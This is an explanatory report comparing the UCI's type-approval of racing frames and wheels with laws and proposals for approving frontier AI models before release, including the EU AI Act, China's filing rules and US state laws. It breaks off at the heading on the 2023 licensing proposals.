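# Type-approval of racing equipment and pre-release approval of frontier AI models

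## What type-approval is and why it is being compared with AI regulation

Type-approval is official confirmation that a design meets set requirements. An authority approves the design once, and the manufacturer may then build any number of copies without submitting each one for testing. Carmakers in Europe work under such a system, and aircraft makers in the United States work under a closely related one. Since 2011 the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), the world governing body of cycling, has run a type-approval system for the frames and forks used in its races. Governments and AI developers are now arguing over whether the most capable AI models should also need official permission before the public can use them.

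People debating whether frontier AI models should need approval before release mostly compare them with medicines and aircraft. Cycling is a smaller and in some ways simpler case. The UCI's equipment rules are public and fairly short, and they explicitly cover how to treat a product still in development and who must be able to obtain the finished one, two questions that also arise for AI.

### The UCI and the reach of its rules

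The UCI began in Paris in 1900. Its constitution (2018) defines it as a non-governmental, non-profit association of national cycling federations. *The Federation*, an undated UCI profile, reports 197 federations and a million licensed competitors, more than 1,500 of them professionals.

The UCI's authority over bicycles comes from the racing licence, not from legislation. The regulations of the UCI (2026) define a licence as an identity document confirming that its holder undertakes to respect the organisation's constitution and rules. A cyclist who never applies for one has no obligations to the UCI, but only licence holders may take part in events that the UCI, a national federation or one of their affiliates organises or supervises. Race organisers, team managers and mechanics also need licences, as do commissaires, the officials who can check equipment, refuse a start or disqualify a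 rider. Riders, teams and organisers accept the rules because the races they care about are run under them.

The UCI does not require bicycle manufacturers to hold a licence, but it influences them through their customers. A professional team has little use for a frame that its riders cannot race on, so a company that wants its bicycles in the big races submits its designs for approval. In the scheme's first year, 57 manufacturers obtained approval for 96 models of frame and fork. By 2023 the yearly figure was 138 framesets from 80 brands, according to the UCI. A frameset consists of the frame, fork, seat post and the frame parts between the head tube and the stem. The UCI also tells buyers that anyone may ride a bicycle without the approval sticker outside competition. Bicycles need approval to enter races, but shops can sell them without it.

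The requirements for the sticker may soon change. In September 2026 the UCI announced a full review of the Lugano Charter, its founding equipment rulebook and the source of the 6.8 kg minimum weight and the limits on frame tube shape. Quinlan (2026) reported in *UCI to rewrite the Lugano Charter* that the UCI had proposed no specific changes and would consult the industry on a draft between February and April 2027.

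### Type-approval and four things people confuse with it

Car law defines type-approval most fully. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), type-approval is the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant administrative and technical requirements. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes it more simply as confirmation that production samples of a design will meet specified performance standards. The authority records the product's specification and approves only that specification. European and UN vehicle rules also require an independent body to test and certify the product. Type-approval therefore applies to a design and comes from someone other than its maker, which helps to distinguish it from related procedures.

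A licence permits a person or company to do something. A driving licence, for example, shows that the holder can drive but not whether the car is safe. Similarly, a rider with a valid racing licence may still arrive at the start with a frame that the UCI has not approved.

Every new car sold in the European Union comes with a manufacturer's declaration called a certificate of conformity, in which the maker certifies that that particular car matches the approved type. This declaration depends on the type-approval, without which it would be only the maker's word. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, approval of the whole vehicle authorises the manufacturer to build to a proven specification and then to certify each car itself.

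A register records what exists. Number plates on a new car show that an authority has listed it under a serial number. In Europe, a vehicle must be approved before it can be registered, but registration adds no new test of the design. The UCI's public list of approved framesets looks like a register, but its value comes entirely from the checks a frameset must pass before the UCI adds it.

Inspecting each unit gives a result that applies only to the object examined. In a yearly roadworthiness test, for example, a mechanic examines the brakes and tyres of one car. European law also has an approval for single vehicles, which suits a car that somebody has built at home. Inspection can find wear, damage or alterations that occurred after the original approval. In cycling, which also uses type-approval, commissaires can still check a bicycle whose design the UCI approved years earlier.

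These distinctions matter for AI because people use the word "licensing" loosely in the debate. A licence for a model is a form of pre-release approval, which means the model may not be released until an authority permits it. A licence for a developer would be closer to a driving licence, and one permit could cover every model the company later made. Pre-release review is a broader term for outside testing before release, whether or not the tester can stop the release.

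### Frontier models and the case for checking them first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving such models in a similar way to aircraft, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it behaves and are in practice a single computer file. The developer can keep the file and run the model as a hosted service, to which users send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone with suitable computers to download and run. If it hosts the model, it can watch for misuse, add safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests, or switch the service off. It cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, and as *Certified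 Safe* points out, having the weights is functionally the same as having trained the model oneself.

The argument for checking models before release starts with harms that are hard to undo. A person who has learned from a model how to make a dangerous pathogen still knows it after the developer closes the account, and a cyberattack may have done its damage before anyone traces it to a model. On biological weapons, *Certified Safe* relied on work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the research organisation RAND indicating that the next generation of models might make it easier to create pathogens. That was a forecast about models nobody had yet built, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded harm. The proposal also pointed to competitive pressure on companies to skimp on safety, and to how easily outsiders "jailbreak" models, that is, talk them past their safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework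 for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy document, objects that companies judge for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, which it sums up as "no referee, no rulebook".

The standard precedent for approval before release comes from medicines. In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The company shipped 633 crates. After reports of deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association tested the product for toxicity and found a poison used as antifreeze. Federal inspectors set out to collect the remaining stock, but more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* tells this story as a warning for AI, and it shows why a recall can come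 too late. The comparison may not fully apply to AI, however, because a toxicity test already existed in 1937 and found the poison as soon as somebody ran it, whereas the proposal itself counts the creation of reliable experiments among the main obstacles to approving AI models.

In 2026, events in the United States made a theoretical debate practical. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that a presidential order at the start of June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models already on the market, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both off for everyone, and public access to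 Fable 5 returned on 30 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) traces the licence requirement to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reportedly found, and notes that, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. He argues that even a sound technical case calls for a standard process and proportionate remedies, and that the country had neither.

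In July the administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines.) The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, however, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and he listed which models it covered among those questions.

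### The parts of an approval regime

Every approval regime needs six parts: a scope that defines which products it covers, a standard, a tester, a way of handling changes, an exception for products in development, and a power to refuse approval, with a way to appeal.

Type-approval can cover a narrow range of products. The European Union rules for cars leave out tractors, motorcycles, tracked vehicles and anything built only for the armed services. The UCI's approval procedure for framesets covers road, track and cyclo-cross racing but not mountain bikes. For AI, a common suggestion is a compute threshold, under which a rule applies only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *Certified Safe* adopts one but acknowledges that it may catch models that are safe.

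The standard is what a product within the scope must meet. A standard can also apply to products that don't need approval. According to the UCI's equipment guide, items outside the approval procedures, such as saddles, must still comply with the regulations. Much of the standard for a bicycle consists of dimensions and weights. Somebody would have to write the equivalent for a model that answers questions on any subject.

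The body that tests a product need not be the one that approves it. Under European car law, the approval authority designates laboratories and assessment bodies, called "technical services", to carry out the tests. The Vehicle Certification Agency both witnesses tests and issues certificates, and regards itself as almost unique in doing so. Possible testers for AI models include government bodies, independent evaluators and the developers themselves.

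An approval applies to a recorded specification, so the rules must also set how far a product can depart from it before it needs another review. The UCI forbids modifications by anyone except the manufacturer without prior approval, and its examples include changes as small as filing the safety lugs off a fork. The developer of a hosted AI model can alter it at any time, and the user may see no sign of the change.

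Products in development need separate treatment because a manufacturer can hardly finish a design without testing it. European law lets a carmaker seek approval for an individual prototype that it will drive on the road in a specific test programme. In cycling, a prototype authorisation lets riders race for a limited time on equipment that is not yet on sale. The closest parallels in AI are trials with selected users and internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work, often before release and sometimes without ever releasing it.

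The last of the six is the power to refuse approval, along with some way to contest a refusal. European approval authorities can withhold a certificate or withdraw one they have already granted. Applicants' rights to a hearing vary even within a single organisation. Under the UCI regulations, if a federation refuses a rider a licence, the rider is entitled to written reasons and a chance to argue the case, and can appeal within 30 days on certain grounds, including factual error. But if the commissaires disqualify a rider for racing on equipment the UCI has not accepted, the rider cannot appeal their decision.

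Cycling adds an unusual seventh part to these six, a duty to sell. Type-approval for cars allows a manufacturer to sell a design but doesn't require it to. The UCI requires commercial availability, which means that outside the prototype period, anyone must be able to order the equipment at a published price and receive it within set deadlines. The rule is meant to keep racing fair. Michael Rogers, the UCI's head of innovation, told the UCI's readers that the approval procedure "does ensure a level playing field for all riders in a race", and a team with a frame that nobody else could buy would have an unfair advantage. Much of the worry about frontier models is instead about limiting who can get them, as the American order of June 2026 did. Which of the seven parts would work for AI models?

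## How a racing frame or wheel is approved

The duty to race on approved equipment comes from a single rule, Article 1.3.001 bis of the UCI regulations. In April 2024, the UCI's equipment guide still printed an older wording, which required each licence holder to make sure that the equipment used in a road, track or cyclo-cross event had UCI approval under the Approval Protocols in force (UCI, 2024). These protocols are UCI documents that each set out how one class of equipment, such as framesets or wheels, gets its approval. Under a newer wording, the UCI must issue the protocols, and the article names five of them and the disciplines each one covers. Riders and teams must still make sure that their racing equipment is on the UCI's published list.

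The newer wording comes from an edition of the guide that the UCI labels as applying from 7 September 2027, and parts of it are not yet in force in December 2026. In its regulations, the UCI gives the same date for an amendment on the width of track forks and rear triangles. Limits on track handlebars begin on 1 January 2027. The rule on frame shape, however, has not changed since January 2021, and the guide's wheel rule is the version that took effect on 1 January 2026. The protocols have their own starting dates.

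| Approval Protocol | Disciplines | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framesets | Road, track, cyclo-cross | In force since 2011 |
| Wheels | Road, track, cyclo-cross | In force; the present procedure dates from 2016 |
| Helmets | Road, track, cyclo-cross | Not before 1 January 2027 |
| Prototype equipment | All | Teams need authorisation before racing on it |
| E-bike drive units | All | In use at all UCI e-mountain-bike events since the start of 2026 |

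Unlike frames and wheels, helmets have to meet a standard but don't yet need approval. The UCI (2025) set helmet specifications for mass-start road and cyclo-cross races that took effect in January 2026. They require minimum ventilation and ban visors and anything covering the ears. The UCI has put off an approval procedure for helmets until 2027 at the earliest.

Drive units, by contrast, have both a standard and an approval process in force. Under the standard, for example, a motor may assist the rider only up to 25 km/h and weigh no more than 3.1 kg. The UCI (2025) first used the approval process at the mountain bike world championships in September 2025 and left it to manufacturers to submit their motors.

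In the winter of 2010, the UCI planned to start approvals with frames and forks and later add wheels, saddles, handlebars and clothing, according to BikeBiz's *sticker shock for aero bikes*. Of those four later categories, only wheels have a protocol today. The UCI has described a handlebar protocol as still in development.

### A carbon time-trial frame, from drawing to start line

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new time-trial frame that it will mould in one piece from carbon fibre. Such frames go through the UCI's full procedure, its most demanding route. The manufacturer begins before mass production, while it can still change the design cheaply.

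The applicant first submits an application form with the product's specification and pays a fee. Cycling Weekly's *What is a UCI approved frameset* gives the fee for a carbon frame as 5,000 Swiss francs (CHF) plus tax "per frame size", with a limit of eight sizes, so a full range would cost CHF 40,000 before tax. The UCI's *FAQ* on the 2011 procedure gives the same CHF 5,000 as the fee for a whole model in up to eight sizes. This is much more likely to be right, since the limit of eight would have little purpose if each size were charged separately.

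The manufacturer then submits technical drawings in two and three dimensions. Confidentiality matters because the design is still unreleased. In 2011 the UCI set up an encrypted platform for submitting the documents and promised that they would remain the manufacturer's property.

The UCI checks the drawings against its frame-shape rule, Article 1.3.020, using a method explained in its guide. The checker lays a template of nine rectangular boxes over a side view of the frameset. Each box is 80 mm wide and belongs to one part, such as the top tube, the fork or the seat post. The manufacturer may position the boxes within limits, but the whole frameset has to fit inside them. Triangles with 80 mm sides may fill the corners where most tubes meet, because carbon fibre needs broader curves than metal to carry forces through a joint safely. The joint behind the head tube, at the front of the frame,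 may reach back no more than 160 mm. The UCI added that limit because tubes crowd together at the front of small frames, which could otherwise give short riders an aerodynamic advantage over tall ones.

The tubes are also measured at a series of defined points, where no cross-section may be more than 80 mm or less than 10 mm in any direction. A straight line must fit inside each main tube from end to end, so the tubes can curve only slightly. The centre of the rear wheel must fall inside the boxes for the two pairs of tubes that hold it, which keeps the traditional outline of a bicycle.

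Each of these checks has a definite answer, so two people with the same drawing would reach the same result. A finished frame may exceed a limit by one millimetre, to allow for paint and sponsors' logos. A drawing gets no tolerance, so a designer cannot draw an 81 mm tube where the limit is 80 mm.

If the design fails, the manufacturer can alter it, as road.cc explained when the scheme began. If it passes, the manufacturer supplies a full-scale example of each frame size for measurement, either a prototype or, if the company is willing to take the risk, a frame from the production line. Under the original scheme, EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, did the checking. BikeBiz described how a computerised 3D measuring machine would compare each frame with the drawings EPFL had already approved. This catches a manufacturer whose mould differs from the approved design, whether by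 accident or not.

The UCI allows one month for the drawings and two for the prototypes, and calls the three-month total a worst case. Cycling Weekly also gives three months as the upper limit. road.cc's *Have you ever looked at the small white UCI logo* gives a different timetable, in which manufacturers apply by 30 June for permission from the following 1 January. That timetable is hard to reconcile with the UCI's own paperwork, which includes an approval dated 11 April 2023.

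The UCI issued its *Approval Certificate of a Model of Frameset* (2023) to a Chinese company for a frameset called the SAVA 9. The certificate lists the manufacturer, the brand, the code for the labels, five frame sizes, one fork size and the disciplines in which riders may use the frameset. In it, the UCI certifies that the model complies with the technical regulations in force.

The UCI adds each model to its public list when the model is certified, not when shops receive it, so the list unintentionally reveals new products. BikeRadar's *Newly approved UCI frames give us a taste of the future* found unannounced models from Merida, Norco and Stevens there. After certification, the manufacturer may put a label on every frame and fork it makes to the approved design. The label must be visible, indelible and inseparable from the frame, so makers usually put it beneath the clear lacquer. Only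 the manufacturer may repaint a frame and apply a new label.

The shape of the label shows which version of the requirements a frameset met. The oval label from 2011 covered only the frameset's shape. The UCI introduced a round label in 2019, when it added a safety requirement, and the current rectangular label in 2021, when it extended its checks to the seat post and the spacers under the handlebars.

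On race day, a commissaire who sees the label does not have to measure the whole frame, and the rider is less likely to have a bicycle rejected minutes before the start. In its slides for French commissaires, CIF-FFC (2026) tells them to check that the label is fixed and permanent and that it matches the frame model. If the label is not in order, they record the rider's name, the manufacturer and the model, take a photograph, and pass everything on for the report to the UCI.

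Approval labels can also be forged. The British team Saint Piran put approval stickers on unapproved frames, and sources told Cycling Weekly that the team had tried to imitate the lacquer with clear nail polish. The UCI reserves the right to make unannounced checks at races, trade shows and suppliers' premises, where it can compare a frame with the approved design.

Old frames are a gap in the system. In 2011 the UCI exempted from approval every frame already on sale or in production, although its commissaires could still measure these frames at races. The UCI (2023) later confirmed to national federations and teams that riders could still use unlisted and unlabelled framesets that season in several classes of cyclo-cross event, including continental championships.

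### Shorter routes for other frames

A frame welded or glued together from separate tubes goes through the simplified procedure. The builder submits an application and drawings, without sending a prototype to Switzerland. The UCI checks the dimensions on the drawings, and the frame gets its label. *how does the uci approve bicycles for competitive use*, from COPACI, the Pan-American cycling confederation, describes the same division between conventional frames and moulded, aerodynamic ones. It gives the fees as CHF 5,000 for the full procedure and CHF 3,500 for the simplified one. Cycling Weekly reports the same figures for carbon and metal frames respectively.

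Since the 2011 revision, there has also been an intermediate procedure for moulded frames meant for mass-start road races and cyclo-cross. The UCI decides case by case whether it needs to measure a prototype. This procedure was still in use in April 2023, when the SAVA 9 went through it, though recent accounts of the scheme tend to omit it.

The UCI had several routes partly because a mould can produce almost any shape, whereas tubes limit what a builder can do. It also used them to concentrate its measuring where experience led it to expect violations. According to Cycling Weekly's *UCI reduces fees for approved equipment scheme*, moulded time-trial and track bikes were the two types that had most often broken the technical rules.

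### Wheels

Until the end of 2015, wheels had a separate approval procedure, which covered models made since 2000. The present procedure began on 1 January 2016 and at first applied to mass-start road races and cyclo-cross, according to the UCI's list of approved wheels (2021). The rule in force in 2026 also covers track racing. The UCI keeps a separate list of wheels approved under the old procedure and still allows them in competition.

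The current text, reproduced in Swiss Cycling's national rulebook (2025), sets dimensions and a strength test. A wheel must be between 550 and 700 mm in diameter, including the tyre. For mass-start road and cyclo-cross races, it must have at least 12 spokes, none thicker than 10 mm in any direction, and since January 2026 its rim may be no more than 65 mm deep. As with frames, the UCI allows a 1 mm tolerance for coatings on the finished wheel but none on the drawings.

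The strength test is an impact test from ISO 4210, the international safety standard for bicycles. Front and rear wheels must both meet its requirements, whatever their material or brake type. Rims and tyres must also comply with ISO 5775, which ensures that they fit each other. To apply, the manufacturer sends the UCI a declaration of conformity on a standard form.

Traditional wheels need no application for approval. To count as traditional, a wheel must have an aluminium rim less than 25 mm deep and at least 20 detachable steel spokes, and every component must be identifiable and on sale. Mechanics have built wheels like this for decades from parts by different makers, and often no single manufacturer could apply. The wheels must still meet the general rules on safe equipment.

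A rewritten wheel rule will take effect on 1 January 2028. It keeps the exemption for traditional wheels but gives a new reason for it, that the UCI will assume they comply. It also adds limits on the diameter of the rim itself, from 500 to 622 mm, and requires riders to use the same size front and rear.

### What the UCI measures and what it takes on paper

For its first eight years, the label did not certify safety, though someone buying a bicycle might have taken it for a safety mark. The UCI's *List of Approved Models of Frames and Forks* (2014) carried a warning at the top that approval confirmed the shape of the equipment and "does not certify in any case the safety of the equipment". Manufacturers had to meet the official safety standards, but the UCI did not ask them to prove it.

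Since 2019, the UCI has required every application for a frameset to include a certificate of compliance with ISO 4210, for which it supplies a template. Michael Rogers of the UCI could therefore describe the newest sticker as covering safety and quality as well as technical compliance. The UCI checks a frame's shape from drawings and, on the full route, by measuring the frame, but for strength it relies on a document that the manufacturer provides. It also relies on such a document for the wheel impact test.

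The UCI relies on a certificate, so it does not have to build a laboratory to repeat tests that the industry already carries out. However, its label can be no better than the standard and the testing behind that certificate. Cycling Weekly asked whether approved frames are safer and answered "not exactly". A frame that barely passes ISO 4210 can get the label, while one that its maker tested much more severely may not have it because nobody intended to race it. Brands such as Canyon and Specialized go beyond the standard in their own laboratories.

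Under Article 1.3.002, the UCI accepts no liability for defects in equipment or for equipment that breaks the rules. On the certificate for the 2011 procedure, it told manufacturers that they alone were responsible for the safety of their products and forbade them to imply UCI endorsement. It also based each approval on information the manufacturer had supplied, so an approval based on an incorrect drawing gives the manufacturer little protection.

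### Equipment the rules did not foresee

Type-approval depends on a written specification for the product. The UCI has a separate procedure for equipment that falls outside its specifications, under Article 1.3.004, the rule on technical innovations. It defines an innovation broadly, as a new system, device or item that improves a rider's performance, gives the bicycle new functions, changes its general appearance or affects any other aspect of the regulations. The rule covers clothing, helmets and sensors as well as bicycles. Mountain biking is exempt, and a new design that falls entirely within the existing specifications is not an innovation.

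Nobody may race with an innovation until the UCI has approved it. The applicant submits a file and pays an examination fee, which the UCI's Management Committee sets according to the item's complexity. The UCI has six months to answer from the day the file is complete. If it accepts the innovation, riders may use it at once. Anyone unsure whether a product counts as an innovation should show it to the UCI, which will decide.

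A new frame passes if it fits the boxes, but the UCI has no such test for an innovation. Its experts weigh what the item could do for the sport against its risks and its departure from the rules, then decide "in the interest of the sport". This gives the UCI far more discretion and makes the outcome much harder for an applicant to predict. It also explains why an answer can take twice as long as approving a frame, and why the UCI sets the price case by case.

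When the same kind of novelty keeps appearing, the UCI can write a rule for it. In June 2021 it added a separate article for cameras, GPS units and other onboard devices, and stated that they were not innovations under Article 1.3.004. Riders may now record power and heart rate in competition, but not glucose or lactate. The developer of a new AI model is probably more like the inventor of an unforeseen device than the maker of next year's frame, because the abilities that worry governments often have no specification yet.

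### The launch, the suspension and the second version

The UCI introduced its frameset procedure after several seasons in which commissaires had found teams with frames or equipment that broke the rules. Cycling Weekly's *UCI introduces approved equipment scheme* reported that this had led to hurried changes on the start line. Pat McQuaid, then the UCI's president, presented the idea of approval to bicycle companies at the Eurobike trade fair in 2010. Many of them wanted it, because a company that learned at the drawing stage that a frame was illegal would save the cost of the moulds. Cyclingnews' *UCI to introduce new approval procedure for frames and forks* reported that the UCI also promised to work more closely with manufacturers.

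Bicycle Retailer (2010) reported the publication of the 18-page protocol on 28 December, only four days before it took effect on 1 January 2011. All moulded frames would need the full procedure, at CHF 12,000 per model, while approval for tubed frames would cost CHF 800.

Manufacturers and the cycling press objected to the cost, the delay and the effect on small companies. The website road.cc pointed out that a flat fee of about £8,000 per design would most affect the makers that sold the fewest frames. A company that sold 50 frames of a model would pay CHF 240 per frame, while one that sold 5,000 would pay CHF 2.40. Cycling Weekly's *UCI 'approved' stickers to adorn racing bikes* warned that the procedure could add several months to a production schedule and reduce the number of new products released during a season.

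The UCI met manufacturers at its headquarters on 13 and 14 January. Days later, when the scheme was less than a month old, UCI technology coordinator Julien Carron told them that the procedure "in its current form is suspended until 1st February", according to Cycling Weekly's *UCI suspends equipment approval scheme*.

The revised version cut the highest fee to CHF 5,000 and kept it for moulded time-trial and track frames. Moulded road and cyclo-cross frames moved to the new intermediate procedure, which costs CHF 3,000, and the fee for tubed frames is now CHF 500. The UCI attributed the cut to simpler steps and to economies of scale from the high number of requests. Both may have contributed, but the original fee was probably too high, since it fell by more than half within weeks.

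The UCI also answered the other complaints. It explained in the FAQ that the starting date had been so early because several manufacturers had already waited months to submit their frames. It said it had consulted companies of all sizes beforehand but could not involve every one, and it admitted that its contact with the industry had been poor in the past. It also said the fees only covered its costs. On the complaint about delay, Carron had told Bicycle Retailer (2010) before the launch that the procedure would not affect the coming season, because that season's frames already existed and the procedure applied only to models still at the concept stage.

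The industry quickly accepted the second version. Bicycle Retailer (2011) reported that by mid-March, 17 manufacturers had asked for approval of more than 40 models, and companies including Cannondale and BMC had received the first approvals. The sporting goods industry's world federation was satisfied with the lower fees, according to SGI Europe's *Uci Cuts Certification Fees For Frames And Forks*.

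Small builders also got a discount. BikeRadar's *Custom framebuilders to get discount on UCI approval costs* reported that TFC, a group of 14 framebuilders, had agreed to pass their plans on to the UCI, which would then take 20 per cent off the fee, or CHF 100 for a tubed frame. The low fee helped them more than the discount did, but the price of the simplified procedure has since risen from CHF 500 in 2011 to the CHF 3,500 that Cycling Weekly and COPACI now report. The fee for a moulded time-trial frame is still CHF 5,000.

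## Laws and proposals for checking AI models before release

A rider cannot start a race on a new frame until the UCI has approved it. Few governments require similar approval for AI models. China comes closest, because a company there must complete a government filing before it offers a chatbot to the public. The European Union and three American states require developers to assess their models and report on them, but let them release the models without waiting for approval. The federal testing schemes in the United States are voluntary. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals differ on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

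Laws and proposals for checking AI models before release differ in which models they cover, who tests those models and how long before release, whether anyone can stop a release, and what penalties they impose.

| Scheme | Which models | Who tests | When | Power to stop a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer; the AI Office may evaluate | Before market entry, with no waiting period | No approval step; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
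| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | The provider, then the regulator | Before public launch | Yes | Correction order or suspension |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Frontier models, mainly from developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No waiting period | No | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
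| CAISI agreements | Models from participating developers | CAISI and other agencies | Before release, with no published period | No | None |
| June order and August framework | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | None |
| White House accord | Models from six signatories | The company and an auditor it hires | Not tied to a release | No | None |
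| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models, threshold undefined | CAISI | Before release, up to a deadline | No | Liability for severe harms |
| Anthropic's framework | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, from large developers | The developer and an independent evaluator | Before deployment | Yes | Rising fines tied to global revenue |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The most capable models | In dispute | Not settled | Yes, with a court challenge | Not settled |

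### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has rules for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that its model will meet it. In the same notification, the developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

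Because developers plan their computing before a large training run, they may notify the Commission months before anyone can use the model. But Article 2(8) of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission can therefore know that a powerful model is coming while the Act doesn't cover most of the work on it.

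Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must also evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties requires the provider to seek permission to release the model.

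The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code with a safety chapter written by working groups of independent experts, led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A developer that signs the code agrees to give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP, the report covers the systemic risks identified, the analysis of them and the measures taken against them. Signatories must follow the same risk process before significantly updating an existing model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET considers the safety chapter well ahead of current industry practice but says its benefit depends on wide adoption.

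A model report resembles the drawings that a bicycle maker sends to the UCI. Both describe a product that the public has not yet seen and on which the maker has done most of the work. However, the bicycle maker must wait for the UCI's answer, while the AI developer meets its obligation by reporting and may release the model the same day.

The European Union could have required approval before release for general-purpose AI models, as it already requires type-approval before a new car model is sold. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before sale for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems have a stated purpose, so an assessor can check whether they do one job properly. General-purpose models have no such purpose, and legislators gave their providers continuing duties instead.

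The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph of Harvard Kennedy School describes its powers as a ladder. The AI Office can first demand documents. If these leave doubts, or if a scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access, which can extend to source code. Finally, the Commission can require the developer to make changes or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For most breaches the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

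The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act apply mainly to models already in use, but they may still influence a release. A developer that expects a dispute with the Commission has a reason to settle it early, and the Act lets it offer commitments that address a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does with companies under EU competition law.

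In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice and says they will continue, and perhaps intensify, after August. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise expects the AI Office to use its formal powers only where a dialogue fails to resolve its concerns. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised more trust to developers that sign the code and told those that don't to prepare for more requests for information. As of May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed, and Meta was the most prominent developer that had not.

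### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services offered to the public that have "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people socially. The provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rule has no compute threshold, so it covers a small model behind a popular chatbot but not a much larger one that a company uses only internally.

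The provider first tests the service, itself or through a contractor, and sends the results with its application. The regulator's provincial office then examines the service before the national office decides. Legally this is a filing rather than a licence, but the company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the filing is complete, so it is pre-release approval as this report defines it. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have passed, as the UCI does with framesets. By the end of 2024, 302 services had passed, 238 of them that year, and the list has grown since.

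Chinese regulators also set numerical pass marks, which other governments have not done. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that listed 31 risks. It required a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. Two assessors with the same questions and answers should reach roughly the same verdict, as should two assessors using the UCI's boxes.

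Yet much of the list concerns speech. The first group of risks is content that conflicts with "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of personal rights. A high refusal rate on those questions gives the regulator little information about whether a model could break into a bank's computers. The Chinese system shows that a state can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval without halting its industry. It is weaker evidence that approval can catch the dangers that worry American and European officials, because its designers mostly designed it to address other risks.

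A provider that breaks the Measures faces the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws set no penalty for the violation, the authorities can issue a warning and order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and places more duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. By the day they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and employees who raise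 concerns have legal protection.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the same revenue threshold of $500 million and a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold, compared with the European maximum of 3 per cent or more. The fine is negligible for the largest developers, so the law probably relies more on publicity.

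Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Because the audits are yearly rather than tied to releases, a developer that releases a model in February may not be audited until the autumn, by which time it may have replaced the model twice.

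None of the three states requires a developer to wait for official permission. Before release, their laws mainly require the company to write down how it decided that the model was safe enough, and to stand by that account publicly. The company can be penalized for a false statement. Unlike a carmaker's certificate of conformity, the account is not backed by outside approval.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

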